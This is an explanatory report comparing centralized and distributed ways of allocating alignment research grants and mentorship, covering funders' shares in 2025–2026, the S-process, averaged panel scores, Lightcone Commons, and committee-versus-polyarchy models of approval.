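# Centralized versus distributed allocation of alignment research funding and mentorship

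## What is the difference between central and distributed allocation?

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to detect when a system does not. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of this research. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research says the foundation funds this work because AI may reach human level within a decade, and such systems could turn out misaligned, with goals that nobody intended.

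AI companies do some alignment research themselves. Researchers outside the companies rely heavily on philanthropy, and newcomers also need experienced supervisors. The resources to allocate are therefore grants, mentors' hours, and places on fellowships, which are training programmes where a junior researcher (a fellow) works under a mentor. More money can add places fairly easily, but it adds mentors' hours slowly because a mentor has to have done good research first.

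Under central allocation, one body uses one process to make a single decision on each application. Under distributed allocation, several people each commit their own share of the funding or mentorship places without needing the others' agreement.

### Funders, judges and merged decisions

Allocation is central when a vote, an average or a director's signature merges people's judgements into one decision, and distributed when each person commits a share of the resources alone. Arguments about "centralization" in this field tend to confuse this distinction with two others: how many funders exist, and how many people decide inside each one. A system that is centralized in one of these three respects is often not centralized in the others.

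The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was for years a vehicle for one donor, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. It runs a fast-grants scheme in which around 40 people, called speculators, each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund keeps up to date. The money comes from one or two funders, but many people decide independently how to spend it. It is also possible to have many funders and few independent deciders. Lightcone Commons, a platform announced in July 2026, lets donors join a round, split the cost of a project and defer to a common set of evaluators. Each donor keeps control of their money, but if ten donors all defer to the same evaluators, the applicant faces something close to a single decision.

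| Arrangement | Whose money or places | Who judges | What happens to the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officer (a foundation employee who finds and investigates grants) | Usually one foundation's | One officer, often with a superior | One answer for the whole foundation |
| Voting panel | Usually one funder's | Several experts | A vote or average merges them |
| S-process (SFF's main method) | One donor's until 2026, then two donors' | Several recommenders | Each writes a spending plan; an algorithm combines the plans |
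| Regranting | One or more donors' | Each regrantor, a person with a budget to grant at their own discretion | No merging; one yes is enough |
| Mentor choosing fellows | A programme's places | One mentor or a small team | No merging across mentors |

A foundation with forty programme officers is central if one director must approve every grant, and distributed if each officer has a budget and no director. The S-process is harder to classify. It produces one combined recommendation, which puts it on the central side, but it keeps each recommender's plan separate until later in the decision than a vote would. Fellowships vary too, and some, such as MATS, are divided into streams in which a mentor or team of mentors chooses its own fellows.

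### Consistency, diversity and two kinds of mistake

An allocation method is consistent if other competent judges would make the same decision on the same application. The direct test is to send one batch of applications to two panels that do not confer, and count how often they disagree.

A research bet is a line of research that a funder supports although it may well fail. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund likens its approach to that of a venture capital firm, which backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. Fellowship places are also bets. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects on offer at four programmes and described them as "more like a bet than a menu". A set of bets is diverse to the extent that its members would fail for different reasons, so twenty grants to twenty teams pursuing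 one idea amount to something like a single bet.

Consistent decisions don't prove good judgement, because two panels from the same small field may agree due to a shared blind spot. Inconsistent decisions don't necessarily produce diversity either, since judges who disagree at random will spread funding around without particularly helping neglected ideas.

Funders can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose ten people apply to a funder, and four of their projects would produce something worth having. The funder supports three projects, two good ones and a dud. The dud is a false positive, a project the funder should have refused. The two good projects it refused are false negatives. A stricter funder might have refused the dud, but might well have refused another good project too. False positives are also easier to notice. The funder will probably recognize the dud in a year or two, when there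 are no results to report. The people behind the two refused projects may simply take other jobs, and then nobody finds out what their projects would have produced.

### Who holds the money in late 2026

Manifund lists thirteen funders of AI safety and their funding amounts, using best guesses where a funder publishes no figures. The amounts also cover policy work and training, so only part of the money goes to alignment researchers.

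| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 5% | 12 |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | 3% | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% | 2 |
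| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 2% | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | 3% | 8 |

On these figures, the total more than triples from about $570 million in 2025 to about $1.85 billion in 2026, while Coefficient's share falls from 72 percent to 54 percent. Both shares are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, some money appears in two rows because one funder passes it to another, and the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November. The 2025 share is more reliable, since Coefficient's own, narrower count of $351 million for that year would still give it about 69 percent.

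The number of funders is a poor guide to how distributed funding is. By November 2026, Trace, Manifund's database of grants, listed more than 800 funders and over 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion in total, but much of that money came from the largest funder. Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and that the totals for funders who report nothing are guesses.

Two fortunes also fund several of the arrangements in the table, though quite different people do the judging in each. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are Coefficient's main donors. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million recommended in SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn is funding the rest, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. Coefficient in turn gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has since made more than 1,200 small grants of its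 own. Coefficient is bringing in outside donors as well, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million of their money in 2025. That is up to a fifth of Coefficient's total for all causes, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put at more than $1 billion.

People who can commit money alone control very little of the funding. The SFF speculators' budgets total about $20 million. *Where regrantors give* reports that regrantors on Manifund's platform gave out $2.0 million in 2025. Together, these amounts equal a little over 1 percent of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, though the comparison leaves out any discretion the big foundations give their own officers.

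Coefficient's grant to Resolution is at the other extreme. Resolution is a new organization that aims to speed up alignment theory and experiments by partly automating them, and it announced the grant in July 2026. The grant is worth $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Manifund calls it Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. By comparison, all the other funders in the table together gave about $157 million in 2025. Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and that Coefficient is its only funder for now. The unconditional part includes a small budget for regrants to outside researchers, so a little of the money will be allocated less centrally.

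### The money expected from AI wealth

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. His figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. Fortune (2026) cites a similar Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion flowing into philanthropy over several years.

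The spending rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that AI donors, like earlier rich donors, will pay out closer to the floor than the ceiling. US law sets that floor at about 5 percent a year for private foundations, and paying out at that rate would halve Berger's figure. The money is also for every cause, from malaria to farm animals. Still, a twentieth of the $37 billion would equal everything the thirteen AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

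Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The listing meets one of the two conditions behind the projection and lets would-be donors sell some of their shares. Staff could sell 10 percent of theirs on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, the company's pledge alone is worth about $75 billion.

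How much of this money will reach alignment research is unclear. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" what to expect, since Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. They could each pick their own projects, or they could all give their money to Coefficient, which would make allocation more centralized than before despite the hundreds of new donors.

The new money might also shrink before anyone spends it. A week after the listing, Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, published questions he had drawn up for a strategy summit in October, with comments from about five people who know the field. The list, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), begins with the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited a 10 percent estimate from the AI model Claude but would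 have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too, so a crash would hurt both established and new donors. Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. That helps only if technical progress slows along with share prices, and a company can lose most of its market value while its models keep improving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) had already described independent scrutiny of AI as becoming a derivative of the AI companies' valuations, and adding funders does not spread that risk if they all hold the same shares.

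### Few people to spend it

Even without a windfall, the money has outgrown the staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of people doing this work at perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. Divide the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 among them and each is responsible for somewhere between $31 million and $62 million a year. Reading applications is only part of the job, which also includes thinking up new projects and recruiting people to found them. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the careers charity warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy for want of grantmakers. (Coefficient is the charity's main funder, and is itself looking for ways to spend more.)

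A shortage of good projects, as well as a shortage of staff, may limit grantmaking. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that having too few grantmakers had held his team back. But when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. More grantmakers would not have created such projects unless they had also helped to start them.

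A funder in this position can make each grant larger, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. This takes little staff time per dollar, but a single misjudgement wastes a lot of money, and small or unusual projects have to wait. The funder can instead give budgets to other people, which adds decision-makers quickly but lets any one of them fund a poor project without anyone else's consent. Coefficient is trying the second approach in global health, where its *Request for Proposals* (2026) for "Launchpad Funds" invites new grantmaking funds that could each eventually raise and spend $100 million or more from other donors. It took a smaller step in AI safety in September 2026, when it handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, which now decides on these applications in 12 days on average.

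## How do alignment funders decide who gets money?

### Programme staff at Coefficient Giving

Each Coefficient Giving grant starts with one staff member, the grant investigator, who may pick up an application from an open call or find a project themselves. The investigator studies the proposal, then asks a manager, and sometimes other approvers, for conditional approval. According to Coefficient Giving, if the approvers send a proposal back, the investigator revisits it with the applicant and resubmits it. Once the proposal has conditional approval, a separate grants team collects the paperwork and checks for legal restrictions. Coefficient then formally recommends the grant to whichever body will pay it, because the company that employs most of its staff doesn't usually pay grants itself.

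A grant therefore needs the support of at least two people, the investigator and an approver. The investigator can probably turn down a proposal alone, since one that doesn't interest them may never reach anyone else.

Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, had an explicit rule for disagreements between programme officers and its leaders, Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. At least half of an officer's grantmaking had to be grants the leaders supported. Up to 40 percent could be grants that had not convinced the leaders but that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 percent was discretionary, and officers could make these grants after a much shorter process with a few basic checks for risks to the foundation.

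That rule is old, and Coefficient may no longer use it. If it applied to the $1 billion Coefficient expects to give in 2026, officers could commit about $100 million at their own discretion, five times the combined budgets of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators.

The field is small, so grant investigators often know the people who apply. At Coefficient Giving, investigators must disclose any conflict of interest to their manager and any other approvers, and the legal team then recommends how to handle it. Sometimes disclosure is enough. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer evaluates the grant or the investigator withdraws.

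Decision times vary a lot. Resolution waited only six weeks, perhaps partly because Coefficient was keen for the project to exist. A funder short of staff may not consider applications at all. When Open Philanthropy invited short expressions of interest in AI governance, it promised to judge them on a rolling basis but warned that it might stop accepting them if too few staff were free to read them.

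Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that its grant investigators check in with grantees about every six months, and that a grantee who wants a renewal goes through another investigation much like the first. If Coefficient declines to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same level so that the group can wind down or find other funders. The renewal investigation therefore gives Coefficient a chance to catch a grant it should not have made, though it may still pay for an extra year.

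In its newest call, *Project Tailwind*, which was online by September 2026, Coefficient Giving invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and take on problems that "no one owns". This is a natural response to the shortage of ready projects that Favaloro's team found. To the extent that Coefficient's staff choose the problems, their views shape the research before anyone applies. That makes allocation more centralized than in an open call, even if the same people approve the grants.

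### Averages and expert review

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) raise money from donors and let a group of fund managers choose the grants. Their procedures are nearly identical. One manager, called the principal investigator, studies an application and scores it from −5 to +5, where a negative score means the grant would do harm. At the ARM Fund, other managers then read the application and the investigator's assessment, and add their own scores. If the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3, the fund approves the grant and sends it for due diligence on matters such as charity law, which almost all approved grants pass.

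The threshold changes with the fund's finances and the quality of applications. At the LTFF it ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years and was 2.9 when the fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* These differences are small on an eleven-point scale, but they can decide whether a project is funded. If one of five managers gives a project +5 and the other four give it +2, the average is 2.6, which would have passed in earlier years but falls short of 2.9. A project that all five rate +3 passes either way.

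A low score also shifts the average more than a high score does, because most scores of fundable projects are near the top of the scale. Four managers at +4 and one at −3 also average 2.6. One worried manager can in effect block a grant that four colleagues like. The ARM Fund has a reason to accept this, since it tries to screen out projects that might speed up AI progress or give a false impression of safety. But a manager who is mistaken about a project can block it in the same way.

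Managers don't have to persuade one another, so averaging their scores settles most disagreements. The Animal Welfare Fund, which uses the same scale, approves the applications with the highest average scores, rejects those with the lowest, and spends most of its discussion on those near the funding threshold. The scores are not fully independent, because managers who have just read a colleague's case for a grant will tend to score it closer to that colleague's score than they would have otherwise.

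Managers at the LTFF used to rely more on discussion. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how they distributed $923,150 through a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. A year later the fund had five managers and about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year, according to a former chair in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. If one manager investigated each application, each manager had a manageable load of about ten per round. But applicants who missed a deadline had to wait about four months for the next round.

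The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has experts review proposals for its Alignment Project, then selects a whole cohort of projects. The first cohort had 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and new partners brought the Alignment Project's total funding to £27 million. The average project therefore received at most about £450,000. Although a coalition of funders pays for the Alignment Project, applicants face a single selection, and a rejected applicant loses access to all the money pooled for that cohort.

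### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps its judges' opinions separate for longer. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", begins with a small group of recommenders. Tallinn chooses them partly at random, aiming for a range of views and a mix of new and returning people. In the round for the second half of 2023, six recommenders advised two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

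Each recommender writes a marginal value function for every application they evaluate. This is a statement of how much good each further dollar would do, given what the project already has. The recommender can describe the function with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. If it is a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

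v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/M)

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the project has so far, and M is the amount beyond which more is useless. The units don't matter, because the method only compares projects with each other.

Suppose a recommender has $220,000 to divide between two projects. The first dollar to project P is worth 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to project Q is worth 6, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The recommender gives the first $80,000 to P, at which point another dollar to P is also worth 6. The recommender then splits the remaining $140,000 so that the projects' marginal values stay equal. P ends up with $120,000 and Q with $100,000, and one more dollar to either would be worth 4.

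The example also shows a weakness. If Q had convinced the recommender that it could use $600,000, its line would fall more slowly, and it would receive about $117,000 for the same work. Recommenders have noticed that ambitious requests do better, partly for this reason and partly because the amount requested anchors everyone's thinking.

With several recommenders, the algorithm gives each one a simulated budget and has them take turns. On each turn, it allocates a small sum, such as $1,000, from one recommender's budget to the project where, according to that recommender's function, the next dollar would do the most good. The calculation includes what the other recommenders have already allocated, so the value of giving more to a project falls for all of them as its funding grows. If two recommenders share a favourite, they split the cost.

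The first result is a draft. The recommenders meet to discuss their differences and choose topics by approval voting, in which each can vote for as many topics as they like. They then change their functions and the algorithm runs again. This continues until the last meeting ends, when their inputs become final.

Funders evaluate recommenders the same way recommenders evaluate projects. Each funder states how valuable it would be to let a given recommender direct the first dollar, the millionth dollar and so on. In a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million, the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. Funders can also adjust the final amounts or bypass the process. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. Based on the recommenders' inputs, the group would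 have received $223,000, but the grant stayed at $1 million.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

A recommender in the S-process can allocate money to a project without anyone else's agreement. SFF intends this, and warns that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion. The table below shows how far the results can depart from an average. Three recommenders each have $100,000 to allocate, and six projects each need $100,000. Each number is the value a recommender places on a dollar given to a project until the project has its $100,000.

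| Project | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average | Funded by average | Funded by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | No | Yes |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes | No |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |

A panel that ranks projects by average score funds D, E and F, which everyone finds good. Under turn-taking, each recommender spends everything on a personal favourite, and D, E and F get nothing. The difference is largest when money is scarce. If each recommender had $200,000, either method would fund all six projects.

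A recommender who dislikes a project can do little to stop it in this system. If recommender 2 decided that project A was harmful and scored it at −5, the project's average would fall from 4 to 2, but recommender 1 would still fund it in full. In 2019 the process included a veto, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. SFF also has a milder remedy, which is to put an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who wants to disown it publicly. Nobody asked for one in the second half of 2023.

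Turn-taking can also lower the bar for the whole round. In 2021, each recommender, acting alone, would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million because they didn't see enough worthwhile projects. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each supported some projects that the others would not have funded. This could mean that the group found good projects no individual could have found, or that weak projects got through because each needed only one supporter. The evidence on whether a single strong supporter is a good sign comes from other kinds of science funding.

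### Speculation grants and Lightspeed

The S-process is slow, so SFF also has speculators, who can make a grant as soon as they see a promising application. If the recommenders later recommend more than that, the project receives the difference. In 2023, for example, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had already received $250,000 when SFF recommended $410,000, so it was due another $160,000. If the recommendation is lower than the speculation grant, the project keeps the full grant.

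Speculators have also acted as gatekeepers. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that an application normally needed a speculation grant before recommenders would consider it on equal terms with others, although recommenders can now bring in applications that lack one. So applicants have often needed an enthusiastic speculator first, even though the process requires only one enthusiastic recommender.

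In 2023, Tallinn funded SFF and was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure ran. Lightspeed promised a shorter application that would take one or two hours to write. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, about five evaluators judged the applications. They received around 600 requests totaling about $150 million and recommended $9.6 million in grants, roughly 6 percent of the amount requested.

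The two groups of judges considered some of the same organizations. SFF decided its grant amounts after Lightspeed did, and took Lightspeed's grants into account to avoid paying twice. The figures below come from SFF's announcement.

| Organization | Lightspeed recommended | SFF recommended | Earlier speculation grant | Total due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (fellowship programme) | $297,818 | $48,000 | $885,000 | $885,000 |
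| Orthogonal (alignment theory) | $493,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| Palisade Research (AI risk demonstrations) | $401,627 | $164,000 | none | $565,627 |
| Timaeus (interpretability) | $29,400 | $426,000 | none | $455,400 |

The MATS row shows that the fast channel can provide more than the judges recommend. Two groups of judges recommended about $346,000 between them, but MATS already had $885,000 from speculation grants. Across the round, speculation grants and Tallinn's gift to MIT exceeded SFF's recommendations by $2.5 million, or about 12 percent of everything SFF expected to distribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the excess from speculation grants had fallen to $0.59 million by 2025.

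Timaeus is the most interesting case for judging how consistent funders are. Lightspeed's evaluators recommended $29,400, and SFF's recommenders then added more than fourteen times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different budgets and competing applications. Still, if Timaeus had applied only to Lightspeed, its researchers would have had a very different idea of what funders thought of their work.

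### What Lightcone Commons changes

Oliver Habryka, the chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons as a version of the S-process for many funders. The judges, now called evaluators, each submit a funding order, which lists how they would spend a growing sum of money if they were the only funder. An evaluator might give everything to one project until a second becomes an equally good use of the next dollar, then fund both until a third does too. Funders also submit orders, which can include evaluators as well as projects. For example, a funder can give $500,000 to a favourite laboratory and let two evaluators direct the rest.

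Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose funder A has $2 million and funder B has $1 million. Both want a project to get at least $90,000, so A pays $60,000 of that and B pays $30,000. Only A wants the project to get another $30,000, so A pays all of it. The project receives $120,000, of which $90,000 comes from A.

This rule addresses a problem that Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes. Investors want to get into a good company early, but donors would rather go last, since a project that somebody else has funded leaves them more money for their other interests. Under the rule, funders can still be tempted to let others pay. If B hides its interest in the project, A will still value it up to $120,000 and pay the full amount, and B can spend its $30,000 elsewhere. But when a funder changes its plans,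 all the others may respond, and the round closes only once every funder has approved its own final grants. If the funders keep repeating the same changes, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder from the round.

No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Lightcone Infrastructure can refuse to handle a particular payment, but the funder can then pay the project directly. Funders who lock in their grants must send the money within two months, and Habryka says he will permanently bar any who don't.

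An important change is the evaluators' pay, which is 2 percent of the money that goes through them. The platform takes another 3 percent. An evaluator who attracts $3 million earns $60,000 for what Habryka estimates is at least 60 to 80 hours of work in a first round, which may make serious people more willing to do it. But the fee depends on winning funders' confidence and is the same whether or not the grants succeed. Because research grants take a year or more to show results, a well-known evaluator with mediocre judgement could be paid well for several rounds.

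Lightcone Commons also lets a funder give somebody a budget for direct grants, which go out immediately and don't need anyone else's consent. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors who anticipate the evaluators' choices can therefore reuse their money, while those who back projects that nobody else wants run out. Habryka encourages funders to top up grantors whose projects turn out well or narrowly miss being funded in the round. Without these top-ups, the scheme would discourage the unusual grants that an independent budget makes possible.

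A few people still make several of the decisions. Habryka, who is himself an evaluator, picks all the other evaluators except those whom funders bring. Staff give every application several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One reader of the announcement asked whether these ratings would direct money according to the staff's own criteria, which seems a fair worry because evaluators can skip most applications.

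The funders also overlap. The offers listed at launch totaled about $24 million, including $15 million that Tallinn and Moskovitz had tentatively offered. The LTFF and the ARM Fund had each offered about $2 million, and Caleb Parikh, who runs both, is one of the evaluators. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders matching it, so the eight funders on the list were less independent than they appear.

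One application now reaches all of these funders, along with the evaluators and direct grantors. The platform also imports recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. In Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, the organizers ask people not to submit two projects that can't both go ahead. A single panel would choose between them, but funders deciding independently might each fund a different one.

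SFF had run separate tracks for different kinds of work, but by 2025 its recommenders were crossing between them so often that the distinction had lost much of its meaning. Lightcone Commons has no tracks and instead lets funders advertise for the work they want. One example is its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, sponsored by the non-profit Ought. Applications made there also enter the ordinary round.

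Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with recommendations by October 23. By mid-November the organizers had decided the grants and published a report on the round. The grants are too recent to have produced much research, so it isn't yet clear whether the method picks better projects than SFF did. Later rounds will run every three months, and Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

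### Where recommenders think it works badly

SFF's recommenders have complained most about time. In the main 2026 round, they faced more than 200 applications even after the first filter, and SFF expected them to spend about 30 hours on the work. That comes to about nine minutes per application, without counting time for meetings and writing notes. Some put in several times the official hours and still felt rushed. SFF asks all recommenders to become familiar with the whole pool, though not to investigate every application, and recommenders have found the repeated passes through the pool unproductive.

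Lightcone Commons has dropped this requirement, along with compulsory meetings. Evaluators can stay within the subjects they know, which should improve their judgements. But some applications may fall outside everyone's specialty and get no closer review than a staff member's star rating. This seems especially likely for unusual research.

Recommenders also lean on people they know. In the 2021 round, most of the money went to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. SFF has no formal link to the movement, and not all the recommenders belonged to it. But the recommenders had many applications and little time, so it helped a group if someone they trusted could vouch for it. Applicants who fitted a familiar category and knew the right people had an advantage that had little to do with the merits of their projects.

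The LTFF was unusually frank in its 2019 write-ups about how it chose grantees. One manager recommended grants to three independent researchers partly because conversations with them had taught the manager a lot about AI safety. The manager had co-founded a software company with one of the three, and left it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, to assess all three researchers' work. In another case, a manager doubted that a doctoral student's research on limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings would lead to much progress on the central problems. The student got the grant because the manager admired the way he worked and because other alignment researchers whose judgement the manager trusted were excited about the research.

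These contacts provide useful information, particularly about people with no publications. Lightcone Infrastructure chose Lightspeed's evaluators partly for their networks, "including applicants/references". But shared contacts also make it hard to tell how many opinions are independent. If three recommenders each ask the same respected researcher about an application, the algorithm will process three marginal value functions that all depend on that researcher's view.

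## In theory, when should judges decide together and when should each decide alone?

If several people must agree before a project gets money, fewer bad projects get through, but fewer good ones do too. Sah and Stiglitz built a simple model of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985) and added committees to it in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

In a hierarchy, a project passes up a chain and needs every judge's approval, much as a grant at Coefficient Giving needs both an investigator and an approver. In a committee, every judge looks at every project, and a set number must approve it. In a polyarchy, any judge can approve a project alone, as a regrantor can.

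Suppose there are n judges, and each independently approves a given project with probability p. The chance that the project gets through is then:

- hierarchy: pⁿ
- polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
- committee that needs k approvals: the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of n. Judges have some skill, so p is higher for good projects than for bad ones.

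If three judges each approve a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, a good project gets all three votes with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 percent, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 percent. Its chance of a majority is therefore 78.4 percent. The table shows the results of each rule for 100 proposals of equal cost, of which 20 are good.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Good ones funded | Bad ones funded | Share of grants that are good |
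|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 34.3% | 2.7% | 6.9 | 2.2 | 76% |
| Majority | 78.4% | 21.6% | 15.7 | 17.3 | 48% |
| Any one is enough | 97.3% | 65.7% | 19.5 | 52.6 | 27% |

The best rule depends on how much a good project is worth. Suppose that a bad project returns nothing and that the funder can pay for everything the judges approve. Moving from "majority" to "any one" adds the proposals that exactly one judge liked. Only 3.8 of these roughly 39 proposals are good, so the funder pays for roughly 10.3 projects to get one more good one. "Any one" is therefore better than "majority" only if a good project is worth more than about 10.3 times its cost. By the same reasoning, "majority" is better than unanimity once a good project is worth more than 2.7 times its cost. Above about 52 times its cost, the funder should skip the judging and fund all 100.

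These thresholds depend heavily on the pool of applicants. If only 5 of the 100 proposals were good, a good project would have to be worth about 45 times its cost to justify accepting a single yes. If half were good, 3.3 times would be enough.

Sah and Stiglitz sum up the pool in one number:

β = (share of bad projects × loss from a bad one) / (share of good projects × gain from a good one)

If judges are as likely to refuse a good project as to approve a bad one, majority rule is best when β is 1. Approval should require at least a majority when β is higher, and a majority or less when it is lower. In the example, β is 1 when a good project is worth five times its cost. Majority rule then produces a net gain equal to the cost of 45 projects, compared with 25 under either of the other rules.

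A funder who thinks the best alignment projects are worth many times their cost, as the comparison with venture capital suggests, has a reason to fund a project that only one judge supports, while one who expects modest returns from every good project should want more judges to agree.

The judges' time also matters. A committee of three needs 300 readings to get through 100 proposals. A polyarchy can stop at the first yes and needs about 203, while a hierarchy can stop at the first no and needs about 155. Both compare better with the committee when each reading takes a lot of time, which is relevant to alignment because the field is so short of grantmakers. But a committee's members can all read a proposal at the same time, whereas in a polyarchy or hierarchy it may have to wait for one judge after another.

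### When the money runs out

Most funders can't pay for everything their judges like. Suppose a funder can afford only 20 of the 100 proposals. If one judge's approval is enough, 72 proposals qualify, and 20 picked at random from those would include about 5.4 good ones. If a majority is required, 33 qualify, and 20 picked at random would include 9.5 good ones. If the funder chose the unanimous favourites first and then proposals with two votes, it would get 10.9.

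That comparison is unfair to judges who decide alone, because a person with a small budget picks their favourites rather than choosing at random from everything they find acceptable. Sah and Stiglitz note that when the number of grants is fixed, judges in a polyarchy have to set a higher bar than judges in a hierarchy. The better system is then the one that finds more of the good projects.

In a variation on the example, how strict the judges are matters more than how they combine their votes. Suppose each judge scores every proposal with a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve and are large enough to produce the 70 and 30 percent approval rates above. Now raise every judge's bar until exactly 20 proposals get through. About 11 of the 20 are good if any one judge can approve, 12 under majority rule, and 13 if a panel averages the scores. The panel still does better, but its lead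 is much smaller than before.

Judges who decide alone have good reason to be strict even without a fixed budget, because nobody will recheck their approvals and another judge has already rejected some of the projects they see. Allowing for this can reverse the ranking of the two systems. Sah and Stiglitz find that a polyarchy does relatively worse as the pool of projects gets worse if the judges' strictness is fixed. But in an example where two judges choose their own standards and make errors of limited size, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy whenever fewer than half the projects are good. If good projects are rare enough, each judge can set a standard so high that no bad project meets it, and a second judge only adds good projects that the first one missed.

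This is encouraging for distributed allocation, since most funders probably think that fewer than half of their applications are worth funding. But the example compares two independent judges with a two-step approval, and a panel that pools its scores is a stronger alternative. The result also depends on the judges knowing how bad the pool is, and a new regrantor who sees mostly proposals from friends may not know this.

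### Shared opinions and harmful projects

The figures so far assume that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that they judge half the proposals separately and adopt the view of one trusted researcher on the rest. If a single yes is enough, the share of good projects they refuse rises from 2.7 percent to about 16 percent, because when the researcher wrongly rejects a project, all the judges do too. The break-even value stays at 10.3 times the cost, but the choice between rules matters half as much. If the judges copied the same researcher on every proposal, all three rules would give the same result as asking that researcher, but would take three times as much reading.

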